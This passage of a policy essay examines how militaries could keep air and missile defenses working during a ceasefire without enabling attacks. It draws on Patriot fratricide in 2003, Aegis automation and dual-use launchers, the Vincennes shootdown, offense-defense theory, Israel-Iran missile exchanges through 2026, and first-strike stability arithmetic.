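A complete shutdown of Patriot after it hit the Tornado would have left the troops it was defending exposed to ballistic missiles. Intelligence officers had warned that Iraq might use chemical warheads. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles did any damage. According to Riggs, Army commanders credited the first intercept, on March 20, with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters.

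Critics thought that the Army overstated this record. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) notes that the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches but only nine intercepts. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Central Command said that crews had deliberately ignored six missiles because of where they would land, which would explain part of the gap. Sources also disagree on the number of Patriot engagements. Hawley counts 11, of which two hit friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* counts 12, evidently by including the F-16 incident, in which the battery never fired.

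Patriot's errors were rare in one sense. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. Suppose that Patriot mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. That would produce about four false alarms over the whole war. With nine real missiles, the probability that any given alarm was real would be

9 ÷ (9 + 4) ≈ 69 percent.

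If Iraq had fired only one missile, the figure would have been 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent. A pause also lowers the figure because few real missiles remain, so most alarms can be false even with the same software that was accurate enough for the war. The true false-alarm rate in 2003 was probably worse than in this example, since Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks.

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, imposed a much stricter pause. Batteries could no longer fire, even in self-defense, without Air Force approval for each shot. Hawley considered this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can get approval. The stricter pause protected aircraft by taking Patriot out of the war, and Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles for it to stop.

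### What has changed since

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists the first repairs, which were satellite radios for battalion command centers, to reduce isolation, and software that was better at identifying objects. The Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that Tornado crews test their IFF with a controller after takeoff and that they get cockpit warnings of every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, with training and displays to support this.

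Training improved less than the equipment. By 2017, according to Hawley, instructors were using scenarios based on the 2003 accidents and teaching soldiers to question the computer's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still had the authority to approve Patriot shots.

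Little public information from 2025 or 2026 describes how crews use automatic mode or how the Army trains them to leave standby. The Army has begun to replace Patriot's control stations with a network called IBCS, which combines data from many radars. The network should make a battery less isolated, but it could also spread a false track to more crews.

Air defenses still endangered friendly forces and bystanders in the 2026 war with Iran. Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* concluded that an interceptor from an American-operated battery had flown low over a neighborhood where an explosion occurred. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets on March 1 and that all six crew members ejected safely. Central Command did not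 say which weapon had hit the jets, so the incident may not have involved Patriot. The Kuwaiti crews were defending against Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time, a harder mix to sort out than the one Patriot crews faced in 2003.

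## Aegis warships: launchers that serve both attack and defense

A Patriot battery mainly shoots at things in the air, but an Aegis warship both defends and attacks. The Aegis combat system, which the US Navy first deployed in 1983, controls the weapons of more than 80 American cruisers and destroyers. These ships protect fleets from aircraft and missiles. They also carry Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can hit targets on land some 1,600 kilometers away. If a government orders an Aegis ship to stop attacking but keep defending itself, the crew has to separate functions that share a radar, a set of computers and a launcher.

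### Radar, software and launch cells

Aegis carries out a long chain of tasks in seconds, as Watermolen explains in *The shield of the fleet* (2025). The radar detects an object, and software called Command and Decision merges data from several sensors into a single track. Operators choose a weapon, and another program calculates when to fire and where the missile should meet its target. The radar can follow more than 100 targets while guiding missiles, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

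Command and Decision follows preset rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. According to *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), a ship's officers write them months before a deployment to suit the region and its likely threats. Only the captain can activate them, but may delegate this in writing to the officer on watch. Each statement applies one of three levels of automation to a type of target, and a crew can also fire with no doctrine active.

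| Setting | What the software does | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the tracks | Carry out the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Works out more of the firing solution | Take a positive action before the ship fires |
| Auto-Special | Fires at anything that meets its criteria | Step in to stop it |

A captain can mix these levels, for example by using Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles. When Scharre watched a crew fire simulated shots, a manual engagement took well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds.

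The crew also used a key called the Fire Inhibit Switch. When the key is out or turned to red, the weapons get no voltage, so they cannot fire whatever command the software sends. This lets a crew test its doctrine statements safely on the real traffic around the ship. In the demonstration, the officer turned the key to green only to fire each shot and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched.

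With Auto-Special active, however, turning the key to green makes the ship fire if a track already meets the criteria, just as bringing the launchers to ready made Patriot fire in 2003. Aegis crews are better protected from this risk mainly because they train for it and an experienced captain chooses the settings.

The key is also poorly suited to a pause because turning it to red disables all the ship's weapons together. A captain who wants to keep the missile defenses has to leave it on green and rely on software and procedure to prevent Tomahawk launches. That software is still imperfect. In *Aegis Modernization Program*, the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) reported continuing problems with the stability of the system's displays and radar, and judged one recent version unsuitable for operations because of low reliability.

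### One launcher, many missiles

Most Aegis ships fire their missiles from the Mk 41, a block of vertical launch cells beneath the deck. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 41* (2021), the launcher can fire several kinds of Standard Missile, the Navy's main family of interceptors, as well as short-range Evolved Sea Sparrow interceptors, Tomahawks and anti-submarine rockets. Lockheed Martin, which makes the Mk 41, advertises that it supports "any missile in any cell".

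Newer American destroyers have 96 of these cells. An observer sees the same closed hatches whether the ship carries 90 interceptors and six Tomahawks or 36 interceptors and 60 Tomahawks. The Navy could still lock the Tomahawks reliably by giving their cells a separate power switch with its own key.

That solution doesn't work for the SM-6, a Standard Missile that can hit aircraft, missiles, ships and targets on land. DOT&E's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6) Family of Missiles* lists both defensive and offensive uses, and CSIS's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6)* gives the missile's range as 370 kilometers. Shephard Media's *SM-6 engages surface target* describes a test in which an American destroyer fired one at a decommissioned frigate. Locking the SM-6s during a pause removes the ship's longest-range protection against aircraft, but leaving them on means the ship keeps a fast anti-ship missile.

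The Navy could reduce this problem by carrying more single-purpose interceptors. Lockheed Martin's *Aegis Combat System* reports a November 2026 contract to continue adapting the PAC-3 MSE, a newer Patriot interceptor, for Navy ships. The missile is designed for air and missile defense and destroys its target mainly by colliding with it. A captain could leave it on with less risk of alarming an opponent if the opponent could tell which cells held it.

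Navies used air-defense missiles against ships long before the SM-6. On April 18, 1988, the United States attacked Iranian ships and oil platforms in the Persian Gulf after an Iranian mine damaged an American frigate. The Iranian patrol boat Joshan fired an anti-ship missile at three American warships and missed. The frigate Simpson and the cruiser Wainwright, neither of which had Aegis, fired back with SM-1 anti-aircraft missiles. A commander who took part wrote in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Operation Praying Mantis* (1989) that all five SM-1s fired at the boat hit it. He recommended the SM-1 as the first choice against any ship in direct view because of its speed.

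Russia has done the same on land with the S-300, its counterpart to Patriot. From 2022 its forces fired S-300 missiles at Mykolaiv, Kharkiv, Zaporizhzhia and other Ukrainian cities. The British Ministry of Defence judged in July 2022 that Russia was short of missiles designed for ground attack. It also warned that S-300s were likely to miss and hit civilians, because neither the missiles nor their crews were prepared for that role. Ukrainian officials blamed S-300s for a strike that September that hit a line of civilian cars outside Zaporizhzhia and killed about 30 people.

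The S-300 attacks suggest that air-defense missiles are dangerous to targets on the ground even though they are poorly suited to hitting them. A pause agreement that listed S-300 batteries as defensive would have left Russia free to keep them within range of Ukrainian cities.

### The launchers in Romania

The United States and Russia argued for years over whether the Aegis Ashore site at Deveselu, Romania, was purely defensive. Aegis Ashore puts an Aegis warship's radar, computers and launcher on land to stop ballistic missiles. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the two countries from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, or launchers for them. It did not restrict missiles at sea, so a launcher that was legal on a destroyer could be illegal on land.

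Russia's Foreign Ministry, quoted by the International Business Times, called the Romanian launchers a direct violation of the INF Treaty because American ships use the same launcher for interceptors and Tomahawks. The United States replied that the site lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch a Tomahawk. The longer American statement in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* adds that the launcher was different from the ships' Mk 41, though it shared some structural parts. The United States was also building a site in Poland, and it pointed out that its basing agreements with both countries recorded the sites' defensive purpose. Some American experts were unconvinced. *Russia May Have Violated the INF Treaty* (Postol, 2019) argued that both sites could store and launch Tomahawks.

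The INF Treaty ended on August 2, 2019. Sixteen days later, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on a trailer in California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometers. In Willett's *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the launcher tested was not the one in Romania and that Aegis Ashore was "purely defensive".

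The test proved Russia's narrower point, that a Mk 41 on land can launch a Tomahawk once it has the right equipment. It did not show that the Romanian site had that equipment. *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, from the Federation of American Scientists, concluded that Russia's legal case was weak, since the treaty covered such a launcher only if it had launched a banned missile from the ground. But it also noted that Russia had only an American promise to rely on.

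Inspections might have settled the factual question. In October 2020 Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia inspect the Aegis Ashore launchers while the United States checked that a disputed Russian missile was not in Kaliningrad, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. In early 2022 the United States offered to discuss how to confirm that the sites held no Tomahawks, in return for similar access to two Russian bases. El País published the offer that February, and Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks later. The Federation of American Scientists thought Putin might object mainly to having any American missile defenses in Europe, in which case inspections might not have satisfied him.

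The United States said that its site in Romania lacked essential equipment for launching Tomahawks. A paused destroyer has that equipment, and possibly the missiles, on board, and only a lock prevents their launch. Installing missing hardware would take time and might be visible, while a crew can open a lock in seconds. Russia didn't believe the American claim after years of argument, so in the middle of a crisis an opponent is unlikely to believe the weaker claim that a destroyer's launchers are locked.

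### How working defenses help an attack

Even if a destroyer has locked every weapon that can hit a ship or a target on land, its radar can still help another ship attack. A network called Cooperative Engagement Capability lets Aegis ships share radar data precisely enough for one ship to fire at a target that another is tracking. A second destroyer assisted in the SM-6 test against the old frigate. If a pause covers only some ships in a fleet, the others may therefore still have better targeting data than they could collect alone.

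The data link can be cut, but that also weakens the defense, because a low-flying missile below one ship's horizon may be visible to another. Tests in March 2025 with the cruiser Chosin and the destroyer Mustin found problems in both Aegis and the network, so even an intact link may not give a ship complete information.

Air defenses can also protect an advance, as Egypt's did in 1973. On October 14, Egyptian tanks drove beyond the range of their anti-aircraft missiles, and Israel destroyed more than 200 tanks in a day. Aegis covers attacks at sea much as those missiles had covered the tanks. Nicholas Fronzo, who directs the Aegis program at a Navy laboratory, told Watermolen that Aegis ships let aircraft carriers "project power safely", which an opponent would take as a description of an attack.

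Range creates another difficulty, because a long-range interceptor can close an opponent's airspace as well as protect one's own. In May 2023 Ukraine defended itself by shooting down several attacking Russian aircraft over Russia's Bryansk region, and its air force later said it had used Patriot. An SM-6 with a range of 370 kilometers covers about 60,000 times as much area as a close-in gun with a range of 1.5 kilometers.

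### Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, eleven weeks after the battle in which Simpson fired at Joshan, the American Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in the same waters while trying to defend itself, killing 290 civilians. Iranian gunboats had fired at the cruiser's helicopter, and the cruiser had chased them into Iranian waters and opened fire. During the fight, the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, which served both airliners and military jets, and its normal route took it toward the ship.

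The crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The Americans had no evidence that Iran had adapted them to attack ships, but they thought it possible. Vincennes radioed several warnings and got no answer. The captain, Will Rogers, then ordered his crew to fire, about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

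The Pentagon's first account made the plane look much more threatening than it was. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it had been diving outside the civilian air corridor. The official inquiry found it had been climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe later explained that Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the plane had not come to join the surface battle, but "never received the clear evidence," the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports.

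So Rogers was prepared to fire unless he saw proof that the plane was harmless. His own ship's attack on the gunboats made that rule seem reasonable, because a fighter might well have come to help them. If the ship had broken off the chase, he would have had less reason to see an approaching aircraft as part of a battle. Leaving defenses on is therefore much more dangerous when some units are still fighting than when the whole attack has stopped.

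The crew believed they were firing in self-defense, but Iran regarded the shot as a deliberate attack, and another government might have retaliated. Some historians think the shot instead hastened Iran's acceptance of a ceasefire with Iraq two weeks later, because Iranian leaders feared that the United States was entering the war.

Scharre argues that more automation might have prevented the disaster, since a ship following a well-written doctrine statement should not have fired at an airliner on a commercial route. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) likewise blames overloaded commanders and thinks better data processing might have helped. This is plausible, because software can easily tell whether an aircraft is climbing. But a rule to fire at any aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would have produced the same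 result faster.

### Whether weapons can be called offensive or defensive

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether such labels mean anything. Critics have disputed both parts of Jervis's scheme: the distinction between offensive and defensive postures and the idea of an offense-defense balance.

Jack Levy reviewed the literature in 1984 and found that scholars used "the offense-defense balance" to mean different things, including how easy it is to take territory, the characteristics of weapons, and the incentive to strike first. These meanings can conflict. A vulnerable missile silo, for example, gives its owner a strong reason to fire early but cannot take territory. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical analysis.

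Keir Lieber objected on historical grounds in 2000. He tested theorists' usual assumption that mobility favors attackers and firepower favors defenders against major changes in military technology. Railways greatly increased mobility, but in 1914 they mostly helped the defenders. France could move troops by train behind its own front, while the German army had to walk once it had passed the end of its working rail lines. In Lieber's view, leaders' political aims explained their decisions to go to war better than the technology did.

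Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann had defended the balance in 1998 by giving up the labels. They defined it as a ratio:

cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory ÷ cost of the defender's forces.

If a defender has spent $10 billion and an attacker would need $15 billion to win, the ratio of attacker to defender spending is 1.5. Analysts estimate how a war between two particular countries would go, with each side using its weapons as well as it can, and how a change in weapons would alter the result, so they don't have to decide whether a tank or a missile is offensive.

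Levy and Lieber argue persuasively that lists of offensive and defensive weapons don't work well. An SM-6 belongs on both, and whether it serves attack or defense depends on where the ship is and what its captain wants. Glaser and Kaufmann's method avoids this problem because it compares whole forces. But it is hard to apply, because estimating how a war would go takes months and involves a lot of guesswork, and two governments that distrust each other would probably reach different answers.

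The designers of a pause only have to decide which shots a ship may take over the next few hours or days, not predict who would win a war. That decision depends much less on what kind of missile the ship fires.

### Limits on shots instead of weapons

An agreement can limit each shot by its target, range, place and time. American designers already restrict autonomous weapons in this way, Work notes, by limiting the class of target, the size of the search area and the length of the search. The Navy's CAPTOR mine, for example, ignored surface ships and released its torpedo only when it detected the sound of a submarine. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, from the research organization CNA, describes a ship's local defense at sea as a relatively low-risk use of autonomy, partly because there is little else nearby to hit.

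| Limit | Possible rule for a paused destroyer | What the ship gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Fire only at incoming missiles and drones, never at ships or land | The chance to hit the aircraft or ship that launched them |
| Range | Fire only at objects within 20 kilometers | Early shots at high-flying threats |
| Place | Never fire into the other side's airspace, and stay out of air corridors | Freedom to move, and some protection near the boundary |
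| Time | Allow a wider range for the first two hours | Simplicity |

The two-hour period in the last row allows time for missiles already in flight to reach their targets. A Tomahawk fired at maximum range just before the order would need nearly that long.

A range limit costs less than it seems to against missiles that skim the waves. If the radar first sees such a missile at 24 kilometers, the missile takes 13 seconds at 300 meters a second to reach the 20-kilometer line, and the crew can use that time to track it and prepare a shot. If the interceptor flies at 900 meters a second and leaves *t* seconds after the missile crosses the line, the two meet at a distance from the ship, in kilometers, of

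0.75 × (20 − 0.3*t*).

A crew that is ready to fire within five seconds stops the missile about 14 kilometers away and, if the first shot misses, has 46 seconds to try again. A crew that starts preparing only when the missile crosses the line, and takes 50 seconds, stops it less than 4 kilometers away. The radar and tracking software therefore have to stay on and track missiles before they come within the range at which the ship may fire.

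The limit weakens the ship's defense much more against other threats. A ballistic missile falling at two kilometers a second covers 20 kilometers in ten seconds, so it needs a separate rule based on its path. A bomber can launch anti-ship missiles from hundreds of kilometers away, and a captain under these rules could shoot only at the missiles. That makes a deliberate attack easier, and a navy that expected one would reasonably refuse the rules.

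Doctrine statements already provide much of what these rules need, and a crew could test them with the key on red. But a statement controls only the shots that Aegis automates, so an officer could still fire manually at a ship. The Navy would need a simple monitor that checks every launch, including manual ones, and a separate lock on the Tomahawks. The opponent still couldn't see the rules, but it could see some violations, since a missile that flies 200 kilometers has plainly exceeded a 20-kilometer limit, whatever cell it came from. This makes cheating easier to prove but doesn't protect the ship that the missile hits.

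Regulating by type of system is simple, but an exemption for defensive systems could also cover attacks. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal to certify military AI before the Pentagon awards contracts, would exempt "time-critical defensive systems". If such an exemption covered Aegis as a whole, it would also cover an SM-6 aimed at a frigate. An exemption for particular engagements, such as a shot at a missile about to hit the ship, would be much narrower.

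### Drones that can intercept and attack

Cheap drones make classification by type even harder. In 2025 both armies in Ukraine also flew their small attack drones into reconnaissance drones. Ukrainian companies developed faster versions to catch the long-range Shahed drones that Russia launches at cities, and by early 2026 these interceptors were an important part of Ukraine's air defense. The Sting, a well-known model, can fly at more than 300 kilometers an hour. It carries a camera and an explosive charge, so a pilot could also dive it onto a truck.

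Ukraine's Magura drone boats, known for ramming and sinking Russian warships, have also changed roles. In May 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said newer ones, armed with air-to-air missiles, had shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters over the Black Sea. A Russian lookout who sees a Magura approaching can't tell whether it has come to sink a ship or guard against aircraft.

A minimum height would be a useful limit on interceptor drones. Software could disarm the charge whenever a drone flew less than 100 meters above the ground, so it couldn't attack vehicles but could still hit most Shahed drones. However, attackers would soon learn to fly below 100 meters, and at sea the limit would prevent interceptors from hitting missiles that skim the waves. The drone's owner could also remove the limit with a software update, so it would work best alongside a limit on where the drones may fly.

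## Missile defense as a shield during a pause: Israel and Iran since 2024

An interceptor that can't hit a ship or a truck can still help its owner attack, because it stops the missiles that the victim fires back. So a paused force that keeps its missile defenses on may be protecting the peace, or it may be preparing to restart the war while protected from retaliation. Israel and Iran have exchanged missiles repeatedly since 2024, and their conflict provides good examples of both.

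### April 2024: room for a small response

On April 1, 2024, Israel bombed a building in Iran's embassy compound in Damascus and killed several senior Iranian officers. On the night of April 13, Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time, with about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. The Israeli military said that it and its partners, including the United States, Britain, France and Jordan, had stopped 99 percent of them. A few ballistic missiles hit an air base and did little damage, and falling fragments badly injured a seven-year-old girl.

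President Joe Biden reportedly advised Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, to "take the win". On April 19 Israel struck an air-defense site near the Iranian city of Isfahan. Neither government said much about it, and the exchange ended. This episode is the best evidence that missile defense can stabilize a crisis, because the Israeli cabinet would have found it much harder to settle for one small strike if Iran's attack had killed hundreds of people.

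Interception was only one reason the damage was low. American officials said that about half of the ballistic missiles failed at launch or crashed on the way. Iran had signaled the attack in advance, and the drones took hours to arrive, so the defenders had plenty of time to prepare. Biden's pressure may have restrained Israel as much as the low damage did, though it would probably have failed if the attack had caused mass casualties.

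Iran gave much less warning on October 1, when it fired around 180 ballistic missiles. Dozens got through, many hitting the same air base, and one man died. In mid-October the United States sent Israel a battery of THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), which intercepts ballistic missiles on their way down. On October 26, in a much larger raid than April's, Israeli aircraft attacked missile factories and air defenses in Iran. The THAAD battery protected Israelis from another Iranian attack, as the Pentagon said it would, but it also made Iranian retaliation for Israel's raid less dangerous to Israel. Iran could have correctly taken the battery's arrival as a sign that Israel was about to strike.

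### June 2025: an attack from behind a shield

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, commanders and missile launchers. Over the next 12 days, Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel. The Israeli defense ministry said it stopped 86 percent of the missiles. Those that got through killed about 30 people, while the attacks on Iran killed around 1,000.

At an 86 percent interception rate, about one missile in seven gets through. Without interceptors, roughly seven times as many would have landed, and Israel might not have kept up the campaign for 12 days, or even started it. Israel's air strikes also made missile defense easier. By Israel's count, they destroyed about half of Iran's launchers, so later barrages were smaller and used up fewer interceptors.

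American missile defenses also helped to end the war. After American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, Iran gave warning and then fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Patriot crews stopped nearly all of them, nobody died, and the United States chose not to retaliate. President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire on the evening of the Iranian attack.

The ceasefire nearly failed on its first morning. Israel said that Iran had fired three more missiles after the deadline, which Iran denied. They caused no casualties, because interceptors stopped them or they fell in open ground. Israeli planes were already in the air for a heavy response, but after a call from Trump they hit a single radar near Tehran and turned back. A defense-preserving pause should keep interceptors working so that they can stop a late or stray shot, although in this case it also took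 Trump's call to limit the retaliation.

The ceasefire stopped the attacks, but both sides continued missile defense, surveillance and weapons production. The two governments published no agreed terms, and nobody was assigned to monitor compliance. The ceasefire lasted eight months, until February 28, 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials.

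Israel had worked to hide its preparations. On the night of the attack, its chief of staff took his official car home and returned without it, so that satellite photographs would not show a full headquarters. Iran got no useful warning from Israel's missile defenses either, because they had been on throughout the ceasefire. An adversary cannot tell from a defense that is always on whether its owner wants the pause to last or plans to end it.

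### Why the superpowers limited their defenses

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union decided it was safer to leave their cities exposed than to build defenses that might partly work. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide missile defenses. Each country could keep two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. In 1974 they agreed to keep only one site each.

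Cost was part of the reasoning. In the 1960s the Pentagon official Harold Brown had Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, study for most of a year how to limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack. Kent writes in *Thinking About America's Defense* that the study found the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such defense with a larger attack, for less money than the defense had cost. Each side would then spend heavily and end up no safer.

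A partial defense could also make a crisis more dangerous. It would not stop a full attack, but it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a surprise strike on its silos. The defense's owner might therefore think it could strike first and survive. The enemy would know this and might fire early to avoid losing its missiles. Payne (2021), a critic of this theory, explains that under it, each society's vulnerability to retaliation was supposed to remove any reason to use nuclear weapons first or provoke a crisis.

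The treaty's record is mixed. The Soviet Union kept building large missiles with several warheads each, so limiting defenses did not stop the offensive arms race. The United States withdrew in 2002, and neither country has attacked the other with nuclear weapons, with or without the treaty.

### How to measure the temptation to strike first

Analysts were calculating these dangers long before the treaty. *Stability* (1958), a top-secret American paper, used a mathematical model of a surprise missile attack and retaliation to judge proposals for arms inspection. Kent later worked on a more elaborate model at the research organization RAND. RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), which he wrote with David Thaler, defined the term as the condition in which neither superpower thinks the makeup of the two forces gives the other a reason to strike first.

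For each side, the model compares two costs:

cost of striking first ÷ cost of waiting and being struck.

A government gains little by going first if the ratio is close to 1, but if it is close to 0, a government that expects war has a strong reason to start it. Before turning to defenses, *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that the two superpowers' forces were not unduly unstable. It also found that cutting the number of offensive weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more.

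Kent and Thaler (1990) applied the model to missile defense in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* and concluded that nationwide defenses generally weaken first-strike stability when they compete with the other side's offensive missiles. They made a possible exception for a thin defense that could stop an accidental or unauthorized launch, or a small attack by a third country, but the first phase of the defense the United States was then planning seemed to them too large to qualify.

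### A missile exchange worked through

To see where these conclusions come from, suppose country A fires 60 missiles at country B's 80 missiles, and each one that arrives destroys one of B's. B then fires all its surviving missiles at A's cities. Each side's defense, if it is on, stops 20 missiles.

| Defenses on | A's missiles that arrive | B's missiles that survive | Missiles that hit A |
|---|---|---|---|
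| Neither side's | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Both sides' | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Only A's | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Only B's | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With no defenses, A's attack leaves B with 20 missiles, and all 20 hit A. When both defenses are on, B's interceptors save another 20 missiles from the first strike, but A's interceptors then stop 20 of the missiles that B fires back. A can therefore expect 20 hits in either case.

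If only A has a defense, it faces 20 missiles, the most it can stop, so it can attack without being hit. The ABM Treaty's supporters feared this outcome most. If only B has a defense, twice as many of B's missiles survive and A can't stop any of them.

If *a* is the number of missiles A's defense can stop and *b* the number B's can, the hits on A are

80 − (60 − *b*) − *a* = 20 + *b* − *a*,

as long as the answer is not below zero and *b* is no more than 60. Every interceptor on B's side adds one hit, and every interceptor on A's side removes one.

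In June 2025, Israel was in much the same position as A when only A has a working defense. Iran's air defenses could do little against the Israeli aircraft hunting its launchers, while Israel's interceptors reduced the number of Iranian missiles that got through. The comparison is loose, because these were conventional missiles. A government that would never accept 20 nuclear warheads on its cities may accept dozens of conventional ones, as Israel did, so even a leaky defense can make the retaliation for an attack seem tolerable.

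### Launchers or cities

The effects of the two defenses cancel out only because each defense covers the enemy's targets. B's interceptors protect its launchers from A's first strike, and A's interceptors protect its cities from B's response. The table below changes what both defenses cover. It also adds the damage A would suffer if it waited, on the pessimistic assumption that B would then fire all 80 missiles at A's cities.

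| What both sides' defenses cover | Hits on A if it strikes first | Hits on A if it waits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Launchers only | 40 | 80 | 0.5 |
| Launchers and cities | 20 | 60 | 0.33 |
| Cities only | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Defenses around launchers make a first strike less attractive because they preserve the missiles needed to retaliate, while defenses around cities make it more attractive. If A strikes first, B's city defenses don't protect its launchers, and A's city defenses stop all 20 missiles that B has left. Both sides have the same defenses in each row, so equal defenses alone don't make a pause safe.

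Equal defenses therefore leave the expected retaliation unchanged if they cover both launchers and cities and neither can stop an entire attack. By Kent and Thaler's ratio, they slightly reduce the incentive to strike first, because waiting becomes less dangerous. But they increase that incentive if they mainly protect cities and leave launchers exposed.

City defenses are most dangerous when they are large enough to stop a weakened retaliation but too small to stop a full attack. If each side could stop three missiles, A would still take 17 hits after striking first, and either side could withstand a stray launch or two. With ten interceptors each, A would take ten hits, and with 20 it would take none. Larger defenses can't reduce the retaliation further, but they make waiting less dangerous. At 80, neither side can hurt the other's cities, so A has no attack to fear.

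Two countries that built up their city defenses at the same time would have to pass through that dangerous range. Kent and Thaler thought effective bomber forces on both sides would be critical during this transition, presumably because missile defenses can't stop bombers, so retaliation would remain certain.

If B fired first in this example, it could send 80 missiles, lose 20 to A's defense and still destroy all 60 of A's missiles. B would then face no retaliation, whether the defenses were on or off. If A instead kept 30 of its missiles on trucks that B couldn't find, those 30 would survive and A could fire them back. Ten would get through even with B's defense on. Hidden mobile launchers may therefore do more to deter an attack during a pause than any setting of the defenses.

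For a paused force, the calculation favors leaving on a small defense that covers ships, launchers and air bases at least as well as it covers cities. It would stop a stray missile that might restart the war, without making it much safer for the paused side to launch a planned attack. But an opponent can't easily check what a defense covers. A THAAD battery outside an air base may also protect the nearby city, and some interceptors, such as the SM-6, can also attack.

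### How many interceptors are left

The first phase of the 2026 war lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on April 8, and used up American interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. Stock levels are classified, so the figures are estimates, mostly from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organization.

| Interceptor | Before the war | Left in late July 2026 | Return to prewar level |
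|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 759–827 | Three years or more |
| THAAD | About 400 to 452 | 234–278 | End of 2029 |
| SM-3 and SM-6 | Not given | About two-thirds | Early 2029 |

Small Wars Journal gives the prewar Patriot figure and reports that American forces fired 1,060 to 1,430 Patriots in the first 39 days. The July figures for Patriot and THAAD come from Stars and Stripes (2026). The share of naval interceptors comes from CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. CSIS also judged that enough remained for any plausible course of the war with Iran, but it worried more about a war with China.

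The THAAD estimates are the least certain. CSIS earlier estimated that the prewar stock was about 400 interceptors and that 190 to 290 had been used, according to TWZ. TWZ also cites a Washington Post report that about 200 were used to defend Israel. In August, press reports put American use higher, at roughly 80 percent of the stock.

The last column shows why the shortage will persist. Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, puts annual production at about 650 of the latest Patriot interceptors, half of which go to other countries, and 96 THAAD interceptors. The Pentagon has asked for 3,203 Patriots and 857 THAADs in its 2027 budget, but deliveries of both will start no earlier than mid-2029. Park based these dates on the first 39 days of fighting, so the later fighting has probably pushed them back. Before this war, the Pentagon planned to buy only 37 THAAD interceptors in 2026,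 according to CSIS's *The United States Is Set to Buy More THAAD Interceptors*, even though the June 2025 war had probably reduced the stock.

The February 2026 attack went ahead despite that earlier shortage, which weakens the idea that governments attack only when their defenses are fully stocked. But the shortage seems to have affected what the United States did next.

### Pausing because the shield is thin

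The April ceasefire held between Israel and Iran for about eight weeks. On June 7 Israel struck the southern suburbs of Beirut, and Iran answered with a missile barrage that its Revolutionary Guards called a "warning", according to Space War's *Iran launches missiles at Israel for first time since Mideast truce*. The Israeli military said it had intercepted the missiles. Trump said he would tell Netanyahu not to retaliate, because each side had now had its strike.

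This interception did not restrain Israel the way the one in April 2024 had. Israeli aircraft hit air defenses and a petrochemical plant in Iran, and Iran attacked Haifa. The Irish Times' *Israel and Iran end latest outbreak of fighting* (2026) reports that both sides stopped the next day, after Trump intervened.

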